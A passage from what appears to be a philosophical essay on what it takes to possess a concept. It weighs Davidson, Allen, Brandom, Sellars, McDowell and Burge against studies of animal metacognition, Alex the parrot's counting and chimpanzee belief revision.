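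One reply is that the tests are too hard, and that children understand false belief long before they can answer such questions. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for an object where that person had no reason to expect it. Later attempts to replicate results of this kind have had mixed success. If the findings hold up, they would protect Davidson's third premise but threaten his fourth. Children of 15 months have very little language, so if they understand false belief, the concept of belief requires little or no language.

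A better reply is to weaken what the thinker must grasp. The philosopher Adina Roskies points out that Davidson sometimes asks only for a concept of objective truth, and that his idea of triangulation does not require a rich concept of belief. A three-year-old who hears someone call a dog a cat will often say "no, that's a dog". The child treats what the animal is as a fact that does not depend on what anyone calls it, even if the child cannot yet explain how someone came to think otherwise. On this reading, the three-year-old meets Davidson's requirement. But the weaker the idea of truth becomes, the harder it is to see why only speakers could have it. An animal that looks again and abandons its first response might show that it recognises its own mistake, much as the child shows that it recognises someone else's by saying "no".

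Davidson could also accept that three-year-olds fall short of his standard. In *The Emergence of Thought* (1999), he observed that we have one vocabulary for mindless nature and another for thought, but no good way to describe what lies between. Young children might be in between, and we might credit them with beliefs for lack of better words. This position is consistent, but it makes his standard much less useful, because the standard no longer explains what a three-year-old can do with a concept that a pigeon cannot.

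### The sense of sorting correctly

Hannah Ginsborg looks for the understanding of error in the act of sorting. A child who has seen several green things go into a box may add a green spoon without having the word "green" or being able to state a rule. According to Ginsborg, this differs from a merely trained response because the child takes the spoon to belong there, given what has gone in before. She calls this awareness "primitive" because the child need not first recognise a rule and then see that the action conforms to it.

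Ginsborg makes it primitive because the alternative would be circular. If the child judged the spoon appropriate because it fell under the rule "put green things here", the child would already need the concept GREEN, and the account could not explain how anyone acquires that concept. On her view, the child begins with a disposition to go on in a certain way and a sense that this way is right, and the concept develops from both together. Similarly, a child who learns to count in twos and says "42" after "40" may be sure that 42 comes next without being able to state the rule.

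Ginsborg's account requires much less than Davidson's, since the child need not think about beliefs. It also keeps something of Kant's distinction between recognising and merely responding. But a feeling of rightness can accompany any response, including a wrong one. The child might put a blue spoon in the box and feel equally sure. Ginsborg can reply that the awareness never had to guarantee correctness. It only has to involve the child taking the sorting to be correct, which gives a parent something to correct. That seems right, but it leaves open how an observer could tell whether a child has this awareness. A child who protests when someone removes the spoon may have a sense of what belongs there, or may only dislike having the arrangement disturbed.

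### Detecting one's own errors

Colin Allen's proposal is easier to test. In *Animal Concepts Revisited*, from 1999, he holds that it is reasonable to attribute a concept of X to an organism if it:

1. systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs;
2. can detect some of its own errors in discriminating Xs from non-Xs; and
3. can learn to discriminate better as a result of detecting them.

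The second condition is the hardest to meet. Almost any animal that learns from reward will satisfy the other two in a loose sense, because it changes its responses when food fails to arrive. But when a pigeon pecks at a picture of a tree and gets no food, it may register only that this peck went unrewarded. To meet Allen's condition, the pigeon would have to detect that it had misclassified the picture, and the absence of food is at most a clue to that.

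In a passage Parellada quotes, Allen explains that self-correction is significant because an organism that detects its own mistakes needs an internal standard to compare its responses with. The standard must represent the world independently of the organism's current perception, or that perception would have nothing to conflict with. Suppose a dog runs towards a shape in the grass as it would towards a rabbit, sniffs it, and walks away. The dog's sight and smell gave different results, and it treated smell as the better guide. If it then learns to check the smell of similar shapes before running, it meets all three conditions.

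Self-correction also helps with the pigeon that pecks at a shop dummy. Sorting alone could not show whether the bird had made a mistake, but if it looked more closely, stopped pecking and became harder to fool with dummies, there would be some reason to count the first peck as a mistake by the bird's own standard. This solution is only partial, because a creature can wrongly "correct" a response that was right, and self-correction would not help with Quine's example of hearts and kidneys.

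Vervet monkeys show why it is hard to establish that an animal has detected an error. Young vervets give the alarm call for eagles when they see harmless birds, and sometimes falling leaves. As they grow up, they narrow the call to dangerous birds. They clearly discriminate and improve, but they might improve because they notice their own mistakes or because adults react more strongly to correct calls. Parellada argues that Allen's criteria support attributing beliefs about the world to vervets while denying them beliefs about beliefs, a combination that Davidson held to be impossible.

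### Animals that decline to answer

An animal that could tell when it was likely to be wrong would come close to meeting Allen's second condition. Psychologists study this ability as a form of metacognition, which means monitoring or controlling one's own mental states. *The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin*, by J. David Smith and his colleagues (1995), introduced the most influential method. A dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was exactly 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. The lower tones ranged from 1,200 hertz, which was easy, to just below 2,100 hertz, which was very hard. The dolphin got fish for a correct answer and a delay for a wrong one. A third paddle let it skip the trial and move on to an easy one.

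The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes. It also slowed down and wavered between the paddles on these trials. People given a similar task skipped trials in much the same pattern and said they did so when they felt unsure. One objection is that the dolphin may have learned a third category. If tones just below 2,100 hertz often lead to a delay and the third paddle never does, an animal could learn to press the third paddle for "fairly high" tones without registering anything about itself.

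Robert Hampton's 2001 paper *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* avoids this problem by testing memory. A monkey saw a picture on a screen and then waited. On most trials it could choose whether to take a test, in which it had to find the picture among four, and on the rest it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut, which monkeys like, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining the test earned an ordinary food pellet. When the monkey had a choice, it decided before the four pictures appeared, so it could not have been reacting to a difficult display.

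Both of Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take. They also declined more often as the delay grew. On some trials Hampton left out the first picture, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys usually declined. So their choices depended on something connected with the presence or absence of a memory, and probably not on features of particular pictures or just on how long they had waited.

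Later experiments addressed other explanations. In 2006 Smith's group withheld feedback until a monkey had finished four trials, then gave it all the rewards before any penalties. The monkey could not tell which answer had earned which result, but it still skipped the trials that were hardest for it. In 2007 Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace trained two monkeys to bet on answers they had just given. A high bet won three tokens after a correct answer and lost three after a wrong one, while a low bet always won one. The monkeys learned to bet on perceptual judgements, then bet sensibly in a memory task without having to learn again. This suggests that their bets depended on a signal common to both tasks rather than on what they had learned about particular stimuli.

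Human infants also respond to their own uncertainty before they can describe it. Louise Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Sid Kouider reported in 2016 that 20-month-olds who had to remember where a toy was hidden looked to a parent for help more often when they were likely to have forgotten. A child can therefore act on uncertainty at least a year before passing the standard test of false belief.

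### Can an animal do this without monitoring itself?

Peter Carruthers argues in *Meta-cognition in Animals* (2008) that the results need only ordinary beliefs and desires that vary in strength. Suppose one of Hampton's monkeys values the peanut it gets for passing the test at 10 and the pellet it gets for declining at 6. If it has a probability *p* of finding the right picture, the test is worth 10*p* on average, so it does better to take the test only when *p* is above 0.6. With no memory of the picture, it would have to guess among four, and the test would be worth only 2.5. The monkey doesn't need to calculate any of this. If a strong memory draws it strongly to the test and a weak one draws it weakly, it will choose the pellet whenever its memory is weak, without representing that memory as a memory.

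Carruthers explains the dolphin's behaviour similarly. Near 2,100 hertz, its tendencies to press the two main paddles are about equally strong. A mechanism that responds to this conflict might make the dolphin hesitate, look for more information or take a safer option. The dolphin may feel something like anxiety, but the feeling would be about the paddles and what might happen if it pressed them. A language model might likewise decline a question because it has only a weak tendency to give any one answer.

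Smith and his colleagues replied with an experiment in 2013. They taught monkeys to classify displays as sparse or dense. Some monkeys also had a third response for displays in the middle, and others had one for skipping the trial. When the monkeys had to hold something in memory as well, those that could skip did so much less often, while the others classified middle displays almost as before. Skipping a trial therefore appears to draw on attention or working memory in a way that ordinary classification does not, so it involves more than recognising a third category. This counts strongly against the simplest explanation of the dolphin's behaviour. It has less force against Carruthers, who can say that resolving a conflict between options takes attention.

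In 2017 Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues reported that temporarily inactivating parts of the prefrontal cortex made monkeys worse at betting on their memories but left the memories themselves intact. So something in the monkey monitors, in a straightforward sense, the quality of a memory, and it can fail when the memory does not. But a mechanism can respond to the strength of a memory without representing it as a memory, just as a fuse responds to a current without representing it as a current.

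The philosopher Joëlle Proust accepts much of this and still calls the ability metacognitive. She thinks an animal can evaluate its own mental activity through feelings of ease or difficulty, and use them to decide whether to continue, without having any concept of mind. Carruthers keeps the word "metacognition" for thoughts about thoughts. Their disagreement is partly about the word, but Proust also holds that these feelings provide information about how well the animal's thinking is going, while Carruthers thinks they are about the options in front of it.

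Declining to answer is not a very demanding ability. In 2013 Clint Perry and Andrew Barron trained honeybees on a visual task, rewarding right choices with sugar and punishing wrong ones with bitter quinine. The bees could leave without choosing, and they did so more often when the task was difficult, which made them right more often when they did choose. If opting out of hard trials were enough to meet the reflective standard, bees would meet it for whatever they were sorting.

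### Registering an error and understanding it

Kant, Davidson and Allen all require more than the capacity to be wrong, which takes very little to have. McLear distinguishes having a representation that is correct under certain conditions from being in a position to know that those conditions are met. A dog that mistakes a shape in the grass for a rabbit has misrepresented the shape even if it never finds out. It registers the error if something in it responds to the mismatch and changes what it does. To understand that it was wrong, it would have to connect the mismatch with what it had taken the shape to be.

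Suppose a dog barks up a tree at a cat and then sees that the tree is empty. Perhaps the cat has jumped to the next tree, or perhaps it never climbed this one and a squirrel made the rustling the dog heard. In both cases the dog has to stop expecting a cat in that tree, but it was wrong from the start only in the second. A dog that merely registers the mismatch will give up its expectation in the same way in both cases, while one that distinguishes being wrong from being out of date has reason to respond differently. If the cat has moved, the dog should search the nearby trees, but if a squirrel made the noise, it should look for the cat somewhere else and be less quick to take rustling for a cat in future.

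This difference can show in behaviour, so it can be tested without language. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues came close to such a test in *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025). Chimpanzees received evidence that food was in one container, then evidence that it was in another. They changed their minds when the new evidence was stronger and mostly kept to their first choice when it was weaker. They also took account of information that undermined earlier evidence, such as the discovery of a stone that could have made the rattling they had heard. They gave up a conclusion because the evidence for it no longer held, which is more than learning that a choice went unrewarded.

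Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees weigh evidence reflectively. Someone who shares Carruthers's doubts could answer that the chimpanzees were thinking only about food, stones and noises. Once a stone explains the rattling, the rattling no longer makes food likely, and an animal could draw that conclusion without thinking about its own beliefs. This answer is reasonable, but it defends chimpanzees much better than it defends Davidson, because it describes a creature that can discover it mistook one thing for another, and trace the mistake to a misleading sign, without having the concept of belief. The chimpanzee may still lack the general idea that any of its beliefs could be false, including those that nothing has yet called into question. Adults have that idea, and it lets them doubt a belief before anything goes wrong, but it is hard to see why a creature would need it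 to have the concept FOOD.

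## Must one be able to draw inferences and give reasons?

On the justificatory standard, having a concept consists largely in abilities such as drawing conclusions from evidence. A chimpanzee does this when it gives up on a rattling box because a stone explains the noise. Wilfrid Sellars gave the standard its modern form in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), and Robert Brandom and John McDowell developed it in different directions.

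In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom explains that for Sellars an observer needs two abilities. Someone who sees a tomato and says "that's red" must be reliably disposed to respond to red things differently from other things, and must also be able to treat the response as a claim, which can support further claims and for which someone might ask a reason. The speaker did not infer that the tomato is red, but the words would not mean that it is red if nothing followed from them. Sellars concluded that no language could consist only of observation reports.

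### Labelling and describing

Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, argues for this view through a series of examples. The simplest is iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and so in a sense classifies them into two kinds. But everything responds differently to different conditions, so if this were enough for having concepts, everything would have them. Brandom adds that it doesn't matter whether a creature learned its responses or was born with them, because learning explains how the creature came to sort things as it does, but not what it takes them to be.

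His next example involves a person, who receives a wand with a light on its handle and learns that the light goes on when, and only when, the wand points at something "grivey". Doorknobs and cats turn out to be grivey, while microphones and dogs do not. Although the user has plenty of other concepts and can now apply the word without ever making a mistake, they have no idea what it means for something to be grivey. A minimalist could say that the user has at least the concept THING THAT LIGHTS THE WAND. That seems right, but it is not the concept of the property that the wand detects.

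Brandom's third example suggests what is missing. A helper clearing out an attic finds red, yellow and green stickers on the boxes. At first they show only that boxes with the same colour have something in common. Then the owner explains that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means look inside and decide. The boxes and the helper's ability to tell the colours apart haven't changed, but now something follows from a box's having a red sticker. According to Brandom, this turns the stickers from labels into descriptions. He takes the distinction from Sellars, who wrote that words describe objects only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications".

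A parrot might say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, making the same sound as a person would on the same occasions. But it does not infer that the thing is coloured, or that it is not green all over. On Brandom's view, the parrot therefore lacks the concept RED, even though people usually apply that concept just by looking. A listener can still learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell. When a person says "That's red", the listener can also accept the person's claim and use it as a premise in their own reasoning.

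In all four cases, the emphasis is on what follows from a classification. Brandom credits Michael Dummett with the general point that a concept has both circumstances in which it is right to apply it and consequences of applying it. Someone in a position to say either "I will write a book about Hegel" or "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" is, near enough, in a position to say the other. But only the first implies that there will be a book. The two claims have the same grounds but different contents, so a theory based only on when people apply a concept will miss part of the concept.

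Brandom does not object to calling labels "concepts", provided nobody credits a creature that only labels with everything a describer can do. His examples show that labeling and describing differ, but they are less helpful for deciding which real animals do which, because he stipulates that nothing follows from "red" for his parrot. In the attic example, the consequences of a label are practical, such as throwing a box away. A wild parrot that sees a red fruit may likewise approach it, expect it to be sweet and leave the green ones for later. Whether the parrot is describing the fruit depends on whether these reactions count as inferences.

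### Brandom's four layers

Brandom distinguishes four increasingly demanding senses in which a creature can use concepts:

1. It can label things, as the user of the wand does.
2. It can describe things, so that one classification gives a reason for or against another. Someone who sees that a berry is a raspberry, and that it is red, can conclude that it is ripe.
3. It can use descriptions inside compound sentences. Someone can understand "if the red light is on, then there is a biscuit in the drawer" without believing that the light is on or going to look for the biscuit.
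4. It can form complex predicates, such as the one that "Rousseau admired Rousseau" and "Kant admired Kant" share and that "Kant admired Rousseau" lacks.

Compound sentences matter because they separate what someone claims from the act of claiming it. Suppose John says that the traffic light is red. What he said implies that the traffic should stop, while the fact that he said it implies that he can probably see the light. Someone who says "if the light is red, the traffic should stop" uses the same content without claiming that the light is red. Conditionals also let people say that one thing is a reason for another, whereas a creature that can only describe things can at most act on the reason. Brandom follows Gottlob Frege in holding that people can entertain a thought without accepting it because they can use such sentences. Elisabeth Camp's example of chimpanzees that seem to think about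 termites they cannot see suggests that some ability to think beyond the immediate situation comes before the ability to use compound sentences.

Complex predicates are harder to notice because no single word expresses them. All three sentences about Kant and Rousseau contain "admired", but only two have the same name on both sides of the verb. This pattern affects what one can infer, since "Kant admired Kant" implies that someone admired himself and "Kant admired Rousseau" does not. Brandom notes that even simple mathematics depends on concepts of this kind, such as the concept of a set in which every number has a successor.

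Brandom orders the layers logically. He claims that nothing could count as using "red" in a conditional unless the speaker could also describe things as red, and he is not predicting the order in which children learn these skills. Most of the dispute about concept possession concerns the step from labelling to describing, because a person who has never thought about patterns like self-admiration can still have the concept RED. In 2008 Brandom thought that nobody knew which animals could take that step, and asked whether anyone had tried to teach conditionals to other primates.

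### Inferring, giving reasons and criticising them

The phrase "giving and asking for reasons" can cover three abilities. Suppose a woman picking mushrooms recognises one as poisonous. She makes the right inferences in practice when she drops it, washes her hands and checks that her child has not picked another. If the child asks why she dropped it, she may be able to state a reason, such as that it has white gills. She may also be able to assess that reason, perhaps by remembering that some edible mushrooms have white gills too. Someone could act correctly without being able to say why, or repeat a reason learned from a grandparent without ever asking whether it was a good one.

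Christopher Peacocke gave the most precise account of what it would be to make the right inferences. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), in a passage that Fodor quotes, he states what a thinker must do to have the concept of conjunction, which English expresses with "and". Conjunction is the concept C such that, to possess it, a thinker must find inferences of these forms "primitively compelling", and must do so because they have these forms:

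- from *p* C *q*, infer *p*
- from *p* C *q*, infer *q*
- from *p* and *q* as two separate premises, infer *p* C *q*

Here *p* and *q* can be any thoughts. Someone who believes that it is cold and raining must be ready to conclude that it is cold, and also that it is raining. Someone who believes each of these separately must be ready to conclude that it is cold and raining. An inference is primitively compelling if the thinker finds it compelling without deriving it from some other principle.

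The three forms also determine which concept C is, given that none of them may lead from truth to falsehood. The two forms that start from *p* C *q* require the compound to be true only if *p* and *q* are both true. The remaining form requires it to be true whenever both are. Together they fix whether the compound is true in each of the four possible cases, which gives the truth table for "and". Without the form that combines two premises, C could be a compound that is never true, because an inference from something that is never true cannot lead from truth to falsehood.

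Peacocke's condition does not require anyone to state these rules. A child could meet it by eating a biscuit after hearing that there are biscuits and juice, as long as the child concludes that there are biscuits because of the form of the thought. Fodor objects that "because" is ambiguous, since the form might be only the cause of the inference or the thinker's reason for making it, and he argues that the account fails either way. If the form only has to be the cause, the condition requires much less than the ability to give reasons.

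Brandom's requirement lies somewhere between inferring in practice and stating reasons. He says that grasping a concept is a kind of know-how, the practical ability to tell what does and doesn't follow from a claim. But he also places this ability in a social practice, and in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* he describes conversation as a way of keeping score. Anyone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, which brings other commitments with it, and other people may ask what entitles the speaker to it. If all the yachts in the harbour are sloops, someone who claims that the *John B.* is a yacht in the harbour is committed to its being a sloop, whether she knows it or not, and her listeners can hold her to that.

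McDowell thinks possessing concepts requires the ability to assess reasons. He allows that an animal that runs from a predator is responding to a reason, because danger is a reason to run. But he thinks a rational being can also step back from its inclination to run and ask whether it ought to. In *Mind and World* (1994), he holds that conceptual thought requires a standing readiness to reconsider the links between one's beliefs, and to change one's way of thinking if, on reflection, one finds reason to. His reason is that people can be responsible for their beliefs, and it is hard to see how anyone could be responsible for a belief they could never review.

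McDowell need only say that people can review their beliefs, not that they review most of them. Even so, his requirement makes it hard to understand how anyone acquires a first concept. Assessing reasons requires concepts, including some idea of what a good reason is, so a child could not begin with RED and DOG and learn to assess reasons later. Sellars accepted a similar result when he wrote that nobody can have the concept of green without a whole battery of other concepts. McDowell appeals to upbringing, which gradually brings a child into the practice as a whole. Children clearly do learn this way to some extent, but they draw some inferences with "dog" before they can assess any, and McDowell's standard gives us no way to describe what they have at that stage.

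### Sorting chicks without knowing how

Professional chicken-sexers seem to be a clear case of people who apply a concept without knowing their grounds. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as early as possible, because males lay no eggs. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, explains that farmers used to wait five or six weeks for the adult feathers to appear, until people discovered visible differences in day-old chicks in the 1920s. A Japanese school then began to offer two-year courses. Experts look at a chick's rear end and decide its sex with close to 100 per cent accuracy, sorting 800 to 1,200 chicks an hour, but they often cannot say how they decide. One recalled a colleague saying that there was nothing there but he knew it was a cockerel.

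In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom repeats a story that the experts think they are using sight when they are really using smell. He presents it as hearsay, and it fits poorly with Horsey's account of the training, in which teachers point out visual cues and discuss unusual examples. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar reported that brief instructions on where to look and what shape to look for brought beginners up to about the level of a group of experts at judging photographs. So the skill is less mysterious than philosophers have sometimes made it sound. Horsey also argues that the skill is not unusual, because most people cannot say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either.

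That last point makes the case more important, because a standard that excluded chicken-sexers for not knowing their own cues would exclude nearly everyone. Suppose two workers sort chicks equally well and are equally unable to explain how. One knows that the chicks in the left-hand bin are male, that they will never lay and that some will grow up to crow. The other has only learned to put chicks on the left or right according to how they look. On Brandom's view, only the first worker has applied the concept MALE, because only she knows what follows from it, while the second has a label like "grivey". Knowledge of their own cues cannot explain this difference, since both workers have the same amount of it.

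The worker who has the concept knows some grounds for applying it. If a chick he had sorted as male later laid an egg, he would admit a mistake. We can reasonably require someone who has the concept to know some things that count for or against a chick's being male, but not to know which cue produced a particular judgement. An experienced sexer can even give a reason for that judgement, namely that he is very rarely wrong.

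Brandom imagines an expert on Central American pottery who has no reason at all for the beliefs she forms by looking. She can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by sight, but does not believe that she can, and always checks with a microscope and chemical tests. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are usually right. Brandom accepts that when she forms a true belief by looking, she knows that the fragment is Toltec before she runs any tests. But he argues that such cases must be exceptions. People who never gave or accepted reasons could still respond reliably to things, as measuring instruments do, but they could not regard anyone as reliable, because to regard someone as reliable is to treat what they say as a reason for believing it.

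Brandom also argues that a state from which nothing follows is not a belief. This argument matters more to a theory of concepts than the one about reliability, though its conclusion is weaker. It shows that believers must draw inferences but not that they must ever ask each other for reasons, so Brandom needs another argument to show that concepts require a social practice.

### Where reasons stop

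One objection to the justificatory standard is that reasons must come to an end. Someone who says that a lollipop is purple may be able to answer "why?" only with "I can tell by looking". Most people would have little to add if asked why looking is a good way to tell. If having a concept required a reason for every judgement, and a further reason for each reason, nobody would have any concepts.

Brandom holds that a claim can stand without further support until someone has grounds to challenge it. Sellars's story about a tie shop illustrates this. John has learned his colours in daylight and reliably calls green ties green. Then he installs electric lights, and finds that ties that look green to him in the shop are often blue when he takes them outside. He learns to say "it looks green" when he is inclined to call a tie green but knows that the lighting may be misleading him. Before he installed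 the lights, "I can see it" was a good enough defence of his judgement. Afterwards, someone could reasonably ask what light he saw the tie in. Even if reasons always stop somewhere, the point at which they stop can change with the circumstances.

This works for observations, but inferences raise a version of the problem that is harder to avoid. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts this as another premise but still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever. A thinker must therefore make some inferences without first stating a principle that permits them. Peacocke's account allows for this by requiring that certain inferences be primitively compelling.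 Carroll's story is strong evidence that the ability to make inferences is more basic than the ability to justify them.

### Children who cannot justify what they say

Young children use words for years before they can defend what they say with them. Brandom suggests that children begin by sorting lollipops into piles labelled with colour words. Once adults find that a child does this reliably, the child moves on to believing that a particular lollipop is purple, and can give "I can tell by looking" as a reason. It is odd to give this answer so much weight. A three-year-old who picks the purple lollipop because the last purple one tasted of grapes, and is surprised when it tastes of lemon, is already inferring taste from colour. Defending the colour judgement seems to be a separate ability.

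If possessing a concept requires drawing inferences but not giving reasons, Brandom's distinction between labels and descriptions is useful for studying children. *What Frege asked Alex the parrot* (Nelson, 2019) discusses a finding from Karen Wynn's research on counting that some children can correctly answer "how many marbles?" but cannot hand over the right number when asked. On Brandom's account, they know when to apply a number word but not what follows from applying it. Wynn thought that such children might have the concept and lack only the procedure for using it in a new task. Researchers can investigate whether the children have the concept without asking them to justify their answers.

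Assessing evidence appears to be harder for young children than drawing conclusions from it. *Nonverbal Rationality* (Blakey and colleagues, 2025) tested two-year-olds, dogs and pigs with two people who indicated which of two screens hid a reward. One person was always right, and the other was right half the time. Both people then began to indicate the screens in a new way. According to the summary in a later study, *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, neither the children nor the animals then trusted the unreliable person less than the reliable one, even though they had all had evidence of the difference. By McDowell's standard, a two-year-old probably has no concepts. It seems better to say that two-year-olds have concepts but are still bad at judging the sources of their information.

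### What Alex did with numbers

If making the right inferences is enough, some animals may qualify. Nelson accepts Brandom's requirements for the sake of argument and tries to show that a real parrot, Alex, met them. Alex, a grey parrot, could name either the colour or the shape of a key and could also answer questions about numbers. Nelson does not think naming colours and shapes would satisfy Brandom, because nothing about an object's shape follows from its colour. He thinks number is different, for a reason Frege gave in 1884.

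Frege observed that nobody can answer the question "how many?" without knowing what to count. A pile of cards might be one pack or fifty-two cards. He concluded that a statement of number is about a concept, since to say that there are two red keys is to say something about the concept RED KEY, namely that exactly two things fall under it. In modern notation, where F stands for "is a red key", this becomes:

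∃x∃y(Fx & Fy & x ≠ y & ∀z(Fz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

There are exactly two red keys if there is a red key, another red key, and no others. Alex did not need to know any logic to answer correctly, and neither does a child. But Nelson argues that Alex had to connect the number with the category he was counting.

Alex named the size of collections of up to six things with 78.9 per cent accuracy. When a collection mixed different kinds of things, he could count one kind and ignore the rest. Pepperberg also reversed the question, showing him a tray of objects in different colours and asking, for example, which colour there were four of. Alex got 87.9 per cent right, with no special training and no mistakes in the first ten trials. He could therefore go from a kind of thing to its number and back, which the children who could not hand over the right number of marbles apparently could not do. When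 Pepperberg asked which colour there were five of on a tray where no colour had five, he answered "none", a word nobody had taught him to use in this way.

Alex could not easily have got his answers from unintentional changes in a questioner's posture, as Clever Hans did. Hans, a horse who appeared to do sums, only had to tap his hoof until his questioner relaxed, whereas Alex had to produce a word. Nelson adds that Pepperberg varied the order and type of the questions, and that when a trainer mistakenly scolded one of her parrots for a correct answer, the bird sometimes repeated the answer.

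Not all these tasks clearly required inference. A machine with a colour sensor and a counter could report the number of blue things on a tray without inferring the number from their being blue. Nelson's reason for setting aside the colour and shape questions seems to apply here too. The addition tests are more convincing. Pepperberg lifted one cup to show Alex what was under it, put it back, did the same with another cup and asked for the total. Alex had to combine two pieces of information about things he could no longer see, and was right on 84.3 per cent of first attempts. He kept answering "six" for five plus nothing, so his grasp of addition had gaps. But Brandom accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and anyone who requires more inferences than Alex made needs a principled way of saying how many.

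Alex's training in English might still make him a special case, so in *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, Nelson turns to animals without such training. In 1956 Sellars claimed that all awareness of kinds and resemblances depends on language, but he later allowed that animals without language have representational systems of their own. Nelson cites experiments in which crows and amazon parrots saw a pair of identical items and had to choose a different pair of matching items over a mismatched pair. The pairs had no item in common with the first, so the animals had to respond to the relation of sameness. This suggests that they represent something abstract, but it does not show what they can infer from it.

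### Chimpanzees and undermined evidence

The chimpanzee experiments that Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025 test inference more directly, because they examine how a conclusion depends on the evidence for it. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* describes five experiments, all about food in boxes. In the first two, a chimpanzee got one clue before its first choice and a conflicting clue after it. A strong clue might be a view of the food through a window, and a weak one might be a rattle. According to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference summary of the research, the 15 chimpanzees changed their minds more often when the new evidence was stronger. The difference was clear in both experiments (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, each with *p* < .001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less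 than once in a thousand times).

These results could come from a simple rule, such as preferring whichever box has the stronger clue, but two more experiments made that less likely. In one, the chimpanzees saw three boxes, with a strong clue for one, a weak clue for another and none for the last. When the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees chose the one with the weak clue, so they had kept track of it. In the other, they were more likely to change their minds after hearing two different clues for a box, a rattle and the sound of food dropping in, than after hearing the same rattle twice, when the second rattle added little information.

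In the experiment on undermined evidence, the new information only removed the reason for choosing the original box, without favouring the other one. According to the conference summary, the experiment involved 22 chimpanzees and had two versions. In one, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it, which explained what the chimpanzee had seen, or a clear screen, which did not. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter took out either a stone or a leaf. The chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often when the picture or the stone had undermined their evidence (χ² = 16.27, *p* < .001), and the effect was about the same for sights and sounds.

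The leaf is an important control because, if the chimpanzees simply disliked a box that had produced something inedible, they should have abandoned it after seeing the leaf too. But only the stone could explain the rattling. The animals seem to have taken the rattling as evidence of food, and to have withdrawn that conclusion when the stone gave another explanation. This is knowledge of what counts for and against there being food in the box, which the justificatory standard requires, although the chimpanzees show it through their choices rather than in speech.

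Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, found signs of another form of inference. Chimpanzees chose between two cups and could then exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They did so more often when they had not seen where the food went, and they adjusted their decision when they learned what was in the cup they had not chosen. An animal would behave this way if it reasoned that the food was in one cup or the other, was not in that one, and so must be in this one. That pattern of inference helps to define the logical concept OR, as Peacocke's forms do for AND. But the chimpanzees may only have updated how likely each cup was to hold the food, without combining the two possibilities in a single thought.

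Brandom could accept all these results and still deny that chimpanzees have concepts, because nobody holds a chimpanzee to its commitments or asks what entitles it to them. Schleihauf makes a similar distinction in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, where she says that giving and asking for reasons is what makes humans special. That may well be true, but whether a creature must do this to have the concept FOOD is a separate question.

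The best argument that possessing a concept requires being able to give reasons is that something other than the thinker's own dispositions must make an inference right or wrong, and other people's challenges could do this. But a chimpanzee that hears a rattle and concludes that there is food in a box is right or wrong about the box whatever anyone thinks. Other people's reactions also cannot be the final standard, because a whole community can agree on a bad inference, as people once did when they concluded that whales were fish because they lived in the sea. Brandom does not want to say that they were right, so he also needs a standard beyond what anyone is disposed to accept. It is hard to see why that standard should apply only to creatures that argue with one another.

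## Can someone have a concept they only half understand?

People who believed that whales were fish were wrong about whales and drew false conclusions about them, but to be wrong about whales they must have been able to think about them. If they had the concept WHALE, then a person can have a concept while lacking some of the abilities that normally go with it. This is a problem for every standard that treats having a concept as having an ability, because its defenders must then say which abilities a person can lack, and how many.

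### Arthritis in the thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a man with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that having it is better than having liver cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

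Burge then imagines the same man in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply the word "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Until he speaks to the doctor, his body, his pains, his behaviour and the words he has heard are the same as in the first case. But in this community the word does not mean arthritis, and he has no other word that does. Burge concludes that in this case the man has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which is true. Only the community differs between the two cases, so which concepts a person has must depend partly on other people.

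One could instead say that the man in the original story has a private concept that covers both conditions, which we might call THARTHRITIS, a word from Verdejo's *Fully Understanding Concept Possession* (2018). But then his belief about his thigh would have been true, and the doctor would not have contradicted it. The man thinks the doctor did, and he accepts the correction. He was worried about the disease that doctors call arthritis, and he relied on them to know what that disease is. Philosophers call this reliance deference, and it is very common. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because other speakers could tell the two apart.

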